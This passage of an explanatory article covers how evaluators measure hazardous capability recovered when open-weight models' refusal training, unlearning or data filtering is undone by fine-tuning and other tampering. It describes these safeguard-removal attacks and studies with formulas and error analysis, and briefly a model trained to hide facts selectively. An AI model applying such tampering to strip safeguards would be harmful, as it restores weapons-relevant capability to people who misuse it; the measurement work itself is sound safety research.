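# Choosing the reference model for measuring recovered hazardous capability in open-weight AI models

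## What recovered capability is compared with

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and change. Before release, developers usually try to limit how much the model will help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Anyone who downloads it can try to undo those limits, so evaluators do the same, then test the model again to measure how much hazardous capability came back. They compare the result with the score of another model, the reference, which counts as full recovery. The measured recovery for the same tampered model can vary greatly depending on which reference they use.

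### Safeguards

A safeguard is anything a developer does to a model to limit hazardous use. A company that keeps its weights private can also screen what users type, or close a user's account. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that neither option works once the weights are released, because the developer no longer controls the machine on which the model runs. The developer can then rely only on safeguards built into the model itself, which in practice are refusal training, unlearning or data filtering.

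In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) until it declines hazardous requests. This training is not designed to remove facts from the model, and most of them remain.

Unlearning is applied after pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and targets the facts or at least the model's access to them. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that pushes the model's activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) towards those of a novice on hazardous text, and holds them near their original values on ordinary text. Li and colleagues hoped to delete the knowledge, and had some evidence that they had done so, because simple classifiers trained to read the right answer off the activations did only slightly better than chance. But they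 acknowledged that their method does not stop an open model from relearning the material. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) later reported that fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps. That would be remarkably fast for a model learning the biology from scratch, so it seems safer to say that unlearning has so far mostly blocked access to knowledge that is still there.

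Data filtering aims to stop a model from learning hazardous knowledge by keeping hazardous documents out of its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and one on the full data. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter second phase. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text on the subject the filter had removed, but they could still use hazardous information included in the prompt. "Recovery" is a slightly odd word for a filtered model, because tampering adds capability that the model never had.

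### Tampering

Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations to undo a safeguard. The most familiar method is fine-tuning. Other methods include editing the weights directly, without further training, and altering the activations while the model runs, which leaves the stored weights unchanged. Clever prompting ("jailbreaking") is not tampering, because it changes only the input.

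In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish malicious tampering from accidental tampering, in which someone adapts a model for a harmless purpose and weakens its refusals in the process. They ran nine tampering attacks against 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. For every model, at least one attack succeeded while lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. They count an attack as successful only if it stays within this limit. Without the limit, their searches found models that complied with harmful requests but had lost much of the ability that would make compliance dangerous.

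### The usual test: WMDP

Researchers most often measure hazardous knowledge with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It consists of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it to test a new unlearning method.

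Li and colleagues built the benchmark as a proxy because a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Its questions cover precursors to that knowledge, neighbouring topics, or single components of it. The team removed questions that domain experts flagged because they seemed sensitive, and used the 122 withheld biology questions to check the proxy. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy tracks more hazardous factual knowledge, at least for those two models and in that format.

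According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon. A high score is not evidence that a model is dangerous, because the model may still be unable to put the facts together into a working sequence of steps.

Most of the questions look harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The usual scoring method removes most of the remaining refusals. The evaluator takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without needing a written reply, so a model gets a score even if its most likely reply is a refusal.

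The benchmark's size varies between papers. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, whereas Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues count 3,668 in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). A reference score copied from another paper may therefore be based on a different set of questions.

### Why a score of 55% settles little

Suppose a tampered model scores 55% on the biology part of WMDP. That is more than twice the chance level, so the safeguard may appear to have failed.

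If a tampered model that scores 55% is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model Che and colleagues used, a good part of the lost performance is still missing, because the original scored 70%. If it is one of the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, it has surpassed the counterpart that O'Brien and colleagues trained on unfiltered data, which scored 52.79%.

The 55% may not even reflect much biology. O'Brien and colleagues gave three other models the answer options without the questions, and these models still picked the right option between 50% and 55% of the time. Always choosing the longest option gets 46%. Test-writing habits leak information, in other words, and the true floor for a model that is good at exploiting them lies far above 25%. (O'Brien and colleagues also report results on 868 questions that remain after they removed those that all three models could guess.)

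How much capability an attack recovers also depends on the model's score before the attack. Tamirisa and colleagues tested several simpler safeguards alongside their own, and one left the biology score at 50.4% before any attack. A score of 55% after an attack would be a gain of 4.6 percentage points for that model, but 23.8 points for another in the same comparison that started at 31.2%.

Low scores can also mislead, because some of a model's apparent resistance to tampering may just be damage from the safeguard. Che and colleagues tested a safeguard called TAR, which held the biology score to 36% under their strongest tampering attack, the best result of any method they compared. But even before the attack, the TAR model often struggled to produce fluent text, and its score on a conversation test had fallen to 0.12, from 0.78 for the original model.

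### Three scores

An evaluator needs three scores from the same test to interpret a result. The safeguarded score, S, is what the released model achieves before anyone tampers with it. The tampered score, T, is what the same model achieves afterwards. The reference score, B, is the score taken to mean full recovery. The recovery ratio, (T − S) / (B − S), is the share of the gap between S and B that tampering closed.

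The table gives measured values for one unlearning method, RMU, applied to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The reference in every row is Llama-3-8B-Instruct without RMU. The model dates from 2024, and these results are useful here only because two groups published all three numbers.

| WMDP subject and source | S (%) | T (%) | B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Che and colleagues | 26 | 57 | 70 |
| Biology, Tamirisa and colleagues | 31.2 | 64.9 | 70.5 |
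| Chemistry, Tamirisa and colleagues | 27.5 | 46.0 | 47.8 |
| Cybersecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues | 29.5 | 42.2 | 46.4 |

Judged by T alone, the safeguard looks worse in biology (57%) than in chemistry (46%). Compared with B, it looks worse in chemistry, because the chemistry score is within two points of the unprotected model's, while the biology score is 13 points below. Llama-3-8B-Instruct never did very well on the chemistry questions, so there was less to recover.

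The two biology rows also show that T can differ between studies of the same safeguard. Che and colleagues report the most successful of their tampering attacks, while Tamirisa and colleagues report an average over 26 fine-tuning attacks, yet that average is higher than Che and colleagues' maximum. Presumably Tamirisa and colleagues used stronger attacks, or the two groups' versions of RMU differed, or both. In any case, a figure for T means little without a description of the attack.

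### Four candidates for B

S and T come from the model under test. B has to come from somewhere else, and there are four main candidates.

The reference closest to the tampered model is the same model without its safeguard. For refusal training or unlearning, this is the pre-safeguard checkpoint, the saved state of the model just before the developer applied the safeguard. Data filtering leaves no such checkpoint, so the equivalent is an unfiltered counterpart, a model trained in the same way but with any hazardous material left in the data. Comparing the tampered model with this reference shows how much of the capability that the safeguard took away has been restored.

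Another candidate is the base model, which has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. It is convenient because developers of open-weight models often publish it alongside the finished version. Using it as the reference shows how the tampered model compares with what pretraining alone produced.

A helpful-only model is trained or altered to comply with all requests, including harmful ones. Che and colleagues included one in their experiments, a public variant of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that an outside developer had fine-tuned to comply. A helpful-only reference is meant to show how capable a model would be if it never refused.

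Finally, B can come from a different model, perhaps a stronger one or one that is already public. Li and colleagues, for example, reported GPT-4's scores as an upper bound for their benchmark. This reference shows how the tampered model compares with what another system can do.

All four questions are reasonable, but their answers are not interchangeable. The *Deep Ignorance* model with the stronger filter scored 39.91% on the biology questions before any attack. If tampering raised its score to 52.79%, it would match its unfiltered counterpart, and by that reference the filter's effect on the score would be gone. If B were instead the 70% scored by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same tampered model would have covered less than half the distance. That lower figure would not be evidence in the filter's favour, because the filter did not cause most of the gap between the filtered model and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

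### Open-ended hazardous requests

WMDP does not measure whether a model will help when someone plainly asks for help with an attack. Tests of this use open-ended requests that require a written reply, and refusal-trained models decline most of them. In the Llama-3 family, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, and that versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%.

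Grading the content of those replies is much harder. Ideally, an evaluator would have a benchmark of realistic requests with correct answers written by experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such benchmark, and they note that publishing one could be a serious security risk. Instead, they had a language model generate 1,111 questions on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and released the questions without answers. An automated grader then judges whether each reply complies or refuses. The resulting compliance rate is the share of hazardous requests that the model tries to answer, whether or not its answers are correct.

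Their workaround is to multiply the compliance rate by the model's accuracy on WMDP. They call the product "effective dangerous capabilities" and acknowledge that it overstates the danger if a model is worse at dangerous questions than at the benign ones in WMDP.

The type of test also restricts which models can supply B. On WMDP, a refusal-trained model can serve as the reference because the evaluator takes the model's answer from the probabilities of the four answer letters, whether or not it would have refused. Open-ended requests need a reference model that answers them, because most of the original Llama-3 models would give a B below 5%, which almost any successfully tampered copy would far exceed.

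## Calculating the share of capability recovered

Researchers combine the safeguarded, tampered and reference scores in different ways, and the choice of formula alone can substantially change the calculated share of capability recovered. In a hypothetical example, a safeguarded model answers 30% of a set of four-choice questions correctly as released (S = 30) and 55% after tampering (T = 55), while the reference model answers 65% correctly (B = 65).

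| Measure | Formula | Result in the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | T − S | 25 points |
| Plain ratio | T / B | 85% |
| Recovery ratio | (T − S) / (B − S) | 71% |

### What each formula leaves out

Che and colleagues report the results of their attacks as raw gains in the WMDP biology score. The raw gain needs no reference model, and it works well for comparing several attacks on one model, because S and B are the same for every attack and all three measures rank the attacks in the same order. It can mislead when comparing different safeguards or models, because S and B can differ. A gain of 25 points from a start of 30% is full recovery if the reference scores 55%, but only a little over half if it scores 75%.

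The plain ratio has the same form as the "Recovery Rate" that Deeb and Roger (2024) use for unlearned models in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, except that they retrain both models before scoring them. Their aim is to test whether unlearning removed facts from the weights or only hid them. S helps little with that question, because a low score before the attack is consistent with either. However, the plain ratio is flawed as a measure of what tampering changed, because the invented model already has a ratio of 30/65, or 46%, before any tampering.

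The recovery ratio is 0% at the safeguarded score and 100% at the reference score. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) call the same formula "performance gap recovered" in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*. In their version, S and T are an open-weight model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and B is the score of a stronger closed model. The formula comes from research on training strong models with labels from weaker ones. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) and *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) both credit it to Burns and colleagues.

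The recovery ratio doesn't show how high the scores are. A model that goes from 30% to 35% against a reference of 37% also gets 71%, although it has gained only five points and its score is still very low. Readers therefore need S, T and B alongside the ratio.

Che and colleagues' scores for several unlearning methods provide real data for calculating every measure. As before, T is the score after the most successful tampering attack, and B is the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score of 70%. RMU + LAT combines RMU with training against deliberate disturbances of the model's activations, and PB&J and ELM are other unlearning methods.

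| Method | S (%) | T (%) | Raw gain (points) | Plain ratio | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26 | 57 | 31 | 81% | 70% |
| RMU + LAT | 32 | 64 | 32 | 91% | 84% |
| PB&J | 31 | 64 | 33 | 91% | 85% |
| ELM | 24 | 71 | 47 | 101% | 102% |
| TAR | 28 | 36 | 8 | 51% | 19% |

The first three methods look equally weak when measured by raw gain. RMU resisted tampering noticeably better than the other two when measured by recovery ratio, because the other two left more of the capability in place to begin with and their tampered scores ended up closer to the original. The plain ratio is most misleading for TAR, where it suggests that an attacker got half the capability back even though the attack changed the score by only eight points.

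### Correcting for guessing

Much of TAR's 51% could be achieved by guessing. Random guessing scores 25% on four-choice questions, so against the hypothetical reference of 65%, a model that only guessed would have a plain ratio of 25/65, or 38% recovery. This makes low values of the ratio hard to interpret.

The usual remedy is to subtract the chance score c from both numbers, which gives (T − c) / (B − c). In the invented example, this is (55 − 25) / (65 − 25) = 30/40, or 75%. The correction matters less when recovery is nearly complete. Deeb and Roger, who do not subtract chance, report recovery rates of at least 88% for facts learned in pretraining. If their reference had scored 65%, a plain ratio of 88% would fall to about 80% after the correction.

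Subtracting chance from each score does not change the recovery ratio, because c cancels out of both T − S and B − S. The corrected plain ratio equals the recovery ratio when the safeguarded model scores at chance. Here they differ (75% against 71%) because the safeguarded model scores five points above chance, and the corrected plain ratio counts those points as recovered.

This cancelling is useful because the right value of c is open to dispute. On the WMDP biology questions, O'Brien and colleagues' rule of choosing the longest option scores 46%. With c = 46 instead of 25, the corrected plain ratio in the example drops from 75% to 47%, while the recovery ratio stays at 71%.

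Several of the unlearned models in the table score about 25% before the attack, far below what they would get by always choosing the longest option, so they are evidently not using that shortcut. If tampering makes them use it again, their scores could still rise by about 20 points without any recovery of biology knowledge. No formula can separate that gain from the rest of T − S, so an evaluator would have to remove the guessable questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

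Shifting or stretching the scale does not change the recovery ratio, so the ratio also works for tests that are not multiple-choice. Kaunismaa and colleagues apply it to answers graded from 0 to 8, where 4 means parity with a set of comparison answers. A plain ratio of scores on such a scale would depend on where the designers put zero.

### How uncertain is 71%?

Each of the three scores is an estimate from a limited number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). If the invented test has 500 questions, the standard errors are 2.05 points for S, 2.22 for T and 2.13 for B. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or roughly four points, on either side of each score.

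To carry these errors over to the recovery ratio R, consider how far R moves when one score changes slightly.

- One more point on T raises R by 1/(B − S), here 2.9 percentage points.
- One more point on B lowers R by R/(B − S), here 2.0 points.
- One more point on S lowers R by (1 − R)/(B − S), here 0.8 points. The effect is small because S appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

If the three errors are independent, their squared contributions add up:

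Var(R) ≈ [Var(T) + R² · Var(B) + (1 − R)² · Var(S)] / (B − S)²

In the example, the standard error of R is √(4.95 + 0.51 × 4.55 + 0.08 × 4.20) / 35 ≈ 0.079, or 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore about ±15 points, from 56% to 87%. This shows that the attack fell short of the reference, but the interval is too wide to distinguish a 60% recovery from an 80% one. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 4,800 questions, more than WMDP contains across its three subjects.

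The same calculation gives the plain ratio an interval of only ±9 points, but that is not a reason to prefer it. The interval is narrower because both terms of the ratio include the many points that the safeguarded model already had, not because the underlying data are better.

Published error bars often leave out some of this uncertainty. Kaunismaa and colleagues base the standard error of their average only on the variation in the fine-tuned model's scores, and treat the other two models' averages as exact. Doing the same in the invented example would shrink the interval from ±15 points to ±12. Deeb and Roger calculate an upper bound of about ±5.5 points on the uncertainty in a single accuracy, based on 157 questions in each of two runs, but do not calculate the resulting uncertainty in their ratio. With scores of 55% and 65%, an uncertainty of ±5.5 points in each would give the plain ratio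 an uncertainty of about ±11 points.

### When the gap is small

Every term in the variance formula is divided by (B − S)², so the ratio's precision depends largely on the gap between the safeguarded and reference scores. A small gap magnifies the uncertainty, as in *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation*, where an accuracy of 77.5% ± 0.9 points became a recovered gap of 42.1% ± 4.2 points.

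In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the strongly filtered model scored 12.9 percentage points below its unfiltered counterpart on the biology questions. With a gap of that size, a recovery ratio of 71% measured on a 500-question test would have a margin of error of about ±43 percentage points.

With smaller gaps, even the interval formula stops working. It assumes that R changes linearly with errors, which is reasonable only while the denominator stays well away from zero. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists and neuroscientists, recommends Fieller's 1940 method. For the recovery ratio, the method's interval contains every value r for which (T − S) − r(B − S) does not differ significantly from zero.

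For the invented example, Fieller's method gives 56% to 88%, almost the same as before. For the model that went from 30% to 35% against a reference of 37%, again with 500 questions and independent errors, the simple formula gives −4% to 147%, while Fieller's method gives −21% to 273%. If the reference scored 35%, its five-point gap from the starting score of 30% would no longer differ significantly from zero, and Fieller's interval would have no limits.

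If the data are compatible with B and S being equal, they are also compatible with a ratio of any size, so an infinite interval is not a fault in the method. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount.

One option is not to calculate the ratio when the gap is too small. Kaunismaa and colleagues drop any task on which the stronger model leads by four standard errors or less. On a 500-question test, that would mean a gap of around 12 points, so the *Deep Ignorance* gap would only just qualify. The rule is sensible, but it can bias the ratios downward because they use the same scores to select the tasks and to calculate the ratios. A task near the threshold is more likely to pass if its measured gap is too large by chance, which makes its ratio too low. The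 bias is probably minor for tasks with gaps far above the threshold. Franz also warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, the true confidence level of the reported intervals can be arbitrarily low.

For a model with a small gap, it is usually better to report the three scores and the raw gain, and leave the ratio out.

### Using the same questions for all three models

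The ±15-point estimate assumes that the errors in S, T and B are unrelated, as if each model had answered different questions. Normally all three models answer the same questions, so a test that happens to contain many easy ones raises both T and B, and part of the error cancels. According to Miller, this reduces the variance of the difference between two models by twice the covariance of their scores. He calls the reduction "free" because even unrelated models tend to score lower on the same questions.

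Suppose the question-by-question scores of the tampered model and the reference have a correlation of 0.5, as in Miller's illustration, and the safeguarded model's few correct answers are mostly luck and correlate with neither. The interval for the recovery ratio then shrinks from about ±15 points to between ±11 and ±12, with no additional testing.

The evaluator does not have to work out the correlations by hand. The bootstrap, a standard resampling method, takes care of them:

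1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500 in the test, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For these questions, take the results of all three models and calculate S, T, B and the recovery ratio.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the ratios.

Drawing a separate set of questions for each model would lose the benefit. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average but makes an exception for complicated estimators, and a ratio of two differences seems to be one. Bootstrapping does not solve the problem of a small gap. Franz points out that the ordinary bootstrap never produces unbounded limits either, and describes a variant that resamples Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio.

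Pairing requires each model's result on every question. A reference score copied from another paper is usually a single percentage, so the evaluator has to use the wider, unpaired interval, even if the questions were identical.

Questions may also depend on each other. Deeb and Roger found that some WMDP questions draw on the same information, and built a version with less overlap for their experiment. The usual standard error formula treats questions as independent, so it underestimates the error when several questions test the same fact. On one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one given by the usual formula. Resampling whole groups of related questions solves this problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases of the same question, and cites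 a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

Resampling questions does not measure how much T would change with a different random seed or different training examples. To measure that, the evaluator has to run the attack more than once. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can reduce some of the noise. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), a difference between two models was 1.7 standard errors from zero when each question counted once, and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Many attack studies instead report the best checkpoint, which raises T slightly by chance.

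### Results below 0 and above 100%

*Discrepancies are Virtue* notes that the gap-recovered measure usually lies between 0 and 1. Nothing in the formula keeps it there.

A negative recovery ratio normally means T is lower than S. If the safeguarded model was already close to chance, the difference may be noise. Otherwise the attack has probably damaged the model. Kaunismaa and colleagues got some negative values from their control experiments, in which they fine-tuned models on textbooks or on an open-weight model's own answers.

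A ratio above 100% means that the tampered model outscored the reference. For ELM in the table above, the excess is one point on the test, which can be treated as noise. The ratio of about 180% that Kaunismaa and colleagues report for one of their tasks is less likely to be noise. The training data for that task came from a newer model than the one that supplied B, so fine-tuning could add knowledge that the reference lacked. Tampering can add capability as well as restore it, and when it does, "recovered" does not accurately describe the part above 100%.

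Rounding values below 0% up to 0%, or values above 100% down to 100%, hides signs that the attack did damage or that the reference was too weak. It also distorts any average, because it removes random errors in one direction but keeps those in the other.

When the reference model scores lower than the safeguarded model, the formula can give a misleading result that looks normal. With S = 30, T = 27 and B = 26, it gives (−3)/(−4), a recovery of 75%, even though the attack made the model worse. An evaluator should check that B is clearly above S before calculating recovery.

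### Averaging over several tests

To get one overall figure for several subjects, the evaluator can calculate a recovery ratio for each test and average the ratios, or average the scores first and calculate one ratio from the averages. The two methods give the same result only in special cases, such as when every test has the same gap.

Averaging the ratios from separate tests can give a different result from calculating one ratio from the average scores. Suppose that S = 30, T = 60 and B = 70 on one test, so recovery is 75%, and that S = 30, T = 38 and B = 34 on another, so recovery is 200%. The average of the two ratios is 138%, as if the tampered model had overtaken the reference. The average scores are S = 30, T = 49 and B = 52, which give a ratio of 86%.

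The ratio of average scores is a weighted average of the separate ratios, with each test weighted by its gap B − S. The second test has a gap of four points and the first has a gap of forty, so the second gets one eleventh of the weight instead of half. When the gaps are more similar, the two methods give nearly the same result. For the three WMDP subjects on which Tamirisa and colleagues attacked RMU, the average of the ratios is 84% and the ratio of the averages is 85%.

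Kaunismaa and colleagues give every task the same weight, regardless of how many answers they collected for it. This makes sense if each task matters in its own right. However, one extreme ratio can dominate the average. With eight tasks, a single task at 180% contributes 22.5 percentage points. If the tasks are different samples of one body of knowledge, the ratio of average scores seems the better summary.

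Adding more tests does not reliably stabilise an average of unstable ratios. Franz gives the extreme case, in which the numerator and denominator are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Their ratio varies so widely that the mean of a thousand such ratios is no more informative than any one of them.

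## Using the same model without its safeguard

The closest reference for a tampered model is its pre-safeguard checkpoint or, if the developer filtered the training data, a counterpart trained on the unfiltered data. If the reference differs from the released model only in the safeguard, the gap between S and B is the safeguard's effect.

### Who can obtain it

A developer can easily keep a pre-safeguard checkpoint, which is only a saved copy of the weights, but it may be impossible for anyone else to get. A developer that unlearns hazardous knowledge before releasing a model has good reason not to publish the version that still contains it. Academic researchers usually avoid this problem by applying unlearning to a model that is already public, so the original public model serves as the pre-safeguard checkpoint.

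If a developer mixes refusal examples into the same training that teaches the model to follow instructions, there is no checkpoint that can follow instructions but lacks the safeguard. To get one, the developer would have to repeat that training without the refusal examples.

An unfiltered counterpart is far more expensive, because somebody has to train it from scratch. Training one 6.9-billion-parameter model took O'Brien and colleagues about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the compute contract for all their pretraining runs cost $476,000. Their most compute-intensive filtering set-up added 0.83% to the computation of a run. A developer can therefore filter its data with less than 1% more computation, but has to train a second model without the filter to measure the filter's effect exactly.

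Training computation grows in proportion to both the number of parameters and the amount of text. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 1.6 million GPU-hours at the same efficiency. Few developers are likely to use that much computation on a model they never intend to release, and outsiders rarely have the training data. O'Brien and colleagues note in a post about their experiments that no company that reports filtering for safety gives a precise measure of its effect on capabilities. OpenAI, for example, compared its open-weight model gpt-oss with a different model, o4-mini.

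The *Deep Ignorance* models are an exception because anyone can download EleutherAI's unfiltered counterpart, *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, along with the filtered versions and O'Brien and colleagues' edited test questions. A developer that cannot afford to train a full-size counterpart could train a small filtered and unfiltered pair and extrapolate, but O'Brien and colleagues leave to future work how filtering's effect changes with model size.

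### Attacking the reference as well

A tampered model has usually been through extra training that its reference has not. Fine-tuning can raise a score for reasons unrelated to the safeguard, for example by familiarizing the model with the question format or teaching it new facts. It can also damage the model and lower the score.

A matched attack deals with this by applying the same tampering, with the same tuning effort, to the reference model. Suppose an unlearned model scores 60% after an attack, and the original model scores 62% untouched but 68% after the same attack. The unlearned model then has 97% of the untouched original's accuracy, but only 88% of the attacked original's. The 97% overstates what survived unlearning, because the unlearned model's score includes gains that the attack would have given any model.

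Deeb and Roger built a matched attack into their 2024 experiment on Llama 3 8B. The model is now old, but the design does not depend on it. To test whether unlearning removes facts or only hides them, they began with a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed the answer if nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years was correct. Formally, let Y be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U the unlearning method. Removal means that

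I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can calculate this directly for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack:

1. Choose facts that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and apply unlearning to all of them.
2. Retrain the unlearned model on 628 of these facts, written as multiple-choice questions.
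3. Test the model on 157 others.

The retraining questions contain no information about the test facts. If the model answers the test questions well after retraining, the answers must still have been in its weights.

They did this for three sets of facts that Llama 3 had learned in pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from the general knowledge test MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. They compared three unlearning methods. Gradient difference trains the model to do worse on the target facts while keeping its performance on other text. RMU, from the WMDP paper, disrupts the model's activations on hazardous text. The third method trains the model on incorrect answers. In the main comparison, Deeb and Roger limited the strength of each method so that the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on material it was supposed to keep.

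After retraining, every unlearned model had at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model, which was also retrained. Stronger unlearning made little difference. Even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy to 25% on material the model was meant to retain, retraining restored much of the accuracy on the years of events.

Retraining the original also helps correct for inflated scores. For each model, Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights), measured accuracy after each of six passes through the data, and kept the best result on the test facts. Picking the best of many results inflates the score. If the original goes through the same search, its score is inflated in the same way, and much of the inflation should cancel in the ratio.

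### Checking that the attack did not teach the answers

The experiment depends on the retraining facts giving no information about the test facts. To be sure of this for one set of facts, Deeb and Roger paired random names with random birth years. They then took a Llama model that had never seen these pairs, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the rest. The highest score they could get was 31.2%.

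Guessing would score 25% on average, with a standard error of about 3.5 points on 157 questions. A best score of 31.2% over several settings is therefore roughly what guessing would produce, so retraining on some birthdays taught the model almost nothing about the others.

Deeb and Roger could run this control on facts they had invented, but not on facts from pretraining, because every copy of Llama 3 had already been trained on those. For the pretraining facts, the claim of independence depends on how they put together the questions. They cut the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785 by removing questions that used the same templates or resembled each other too closely.

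Deeb and Roger had to teach the model the birthdays by fine-tuning before they could use them in the unlearning experiment itself. RMU still left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods fell below 35%. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a rate that low is close to what a model with no knowledge of them could achieve. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which unlearning can easily reverse.

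An evaluator can fine-tune harmless invented facts into a model, save that version as the pre-safeguard checkpoint, and test unlearning on it. The evaluator then knows exactly what the model has learned, but the test may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for real hazardous knowledge, which models mostly acquire in pretraining. The evidence for this comes from one dataset, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

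The birthday result was also sensitive to a few duplicate names in the data. In an earlier version of the paper, these names appeared with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information after unlearning. When a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the result reversed for two of the three methods. An evaluator should run the never-trained control before trusting a test of this kind.

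A high recovery rate is stronger evidence than a low one, because if a model hid each fact in a different part of its weights, retraining on some facts might not expose the others. Deeb and Roger tested a hard case by training a model to hide the birthdays of some people but not others. Retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden birthdays from 35% to 83%. So retraining can undo fairly selective hiding, although the example was artificial. The method also does not extend easily to skills such as programming, because practice on some problems actually teaches a model to solve others.

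### A filtered model and its counterpart

O'Brien and colleagues trained every model in *Deep Ignorance* with the same architecture and settings, on a total of 550 billion tokens. The first phase used 500 billion tokens of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens that included more science and instruction data. Because filtering left less text, they trained the filtered models on a little of the remainder twice to reach the same total. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. The weak filter did the same in the first phase, but in the second it used a classifier to decide which of these documents to keep.

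The models achieved the following scores on the biology questions in WMDP before any attack.

| Training data | All 1,273 questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.79% | 43.20% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 41.16% | 33.87% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 39.91% | 34.68% | 24.44% |

The robust questions exclude the 405 that three other models all answered correctly from the options alone. The cloze version doesn't show the model the options together. Instead, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, adjusts for the answer's length, and takes the most likely one. The model therefore can't compare the options and pick the longest, a strategy that scores 46% on the full set. Questions with options such as "all of the above" don't work in this format, so the cloze version has 197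 fewer questions than the full set.

The strongly filtered model performs at chance on the cloze questions but about ten points above chance on the robust ones. It may still be using some multiple-choice shortcuts on the robust questions, or it may have picked up enough general biology to eliminate wrong options. For these models, the cloze questions are probably the better basis for a recovery ratio. The gap between the strongly filtered model and its counterpart is 11.9 points on the cloze questions and 8.5 on the robust ones, so the same error in a score changes the ratio less on the cloze questions.

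The strong filter had its largest effect on the 405 guessable questions, where the score dropped from 73.33% to 49.14%. Removing biology papers from the training data should not have lowered the score so much if those questions tested only test-taking habits. Spotting a plausible answer without the question probably takes some biology too, so the robust subset seems to exclude some tests of real knowledge along with the shortcuts.

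Filtering may also have lowered scores by removing examples of multiple-choice questions along with hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after running the documents through the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on the robust questions, and the gap remained, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain it.

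Two models trained separately can also differ by chance, or because other text replaced what the filter removed. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the unfiltered model scored 47% and the weakly filtered one 54%. That difference has no obvious connection with biology, yet it is nearly as large as the strong filter's effect on the robust questions. The biology result is more secure, because O'Brien and colleagues trained models with four combinations of filters, and all four scored between 34% and 37% on the robust questions. However, they compared all four with the same unfiltered model, so if that model happened to be unusually good or bad at biology, B would be wrong in every comparison. A pre-safeguard checkpoint avoids this problem because the safeguarded model starts from its weights.

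### Scores after the attack

In their main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps. They plot the results as curves and conclude that filtering resisted tampering more than ten times as well as safeguards added after pretraining.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-e2e-strong-filter-adversarial*, a published copy of the strongly filtered model after an attack of this kind, comes with exact scores on the robust questions:

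- The filtered model answered 34.56% correctly before the attack.
- It answered 43.43% correctly at its best checkpoint, after 6,500 steps.
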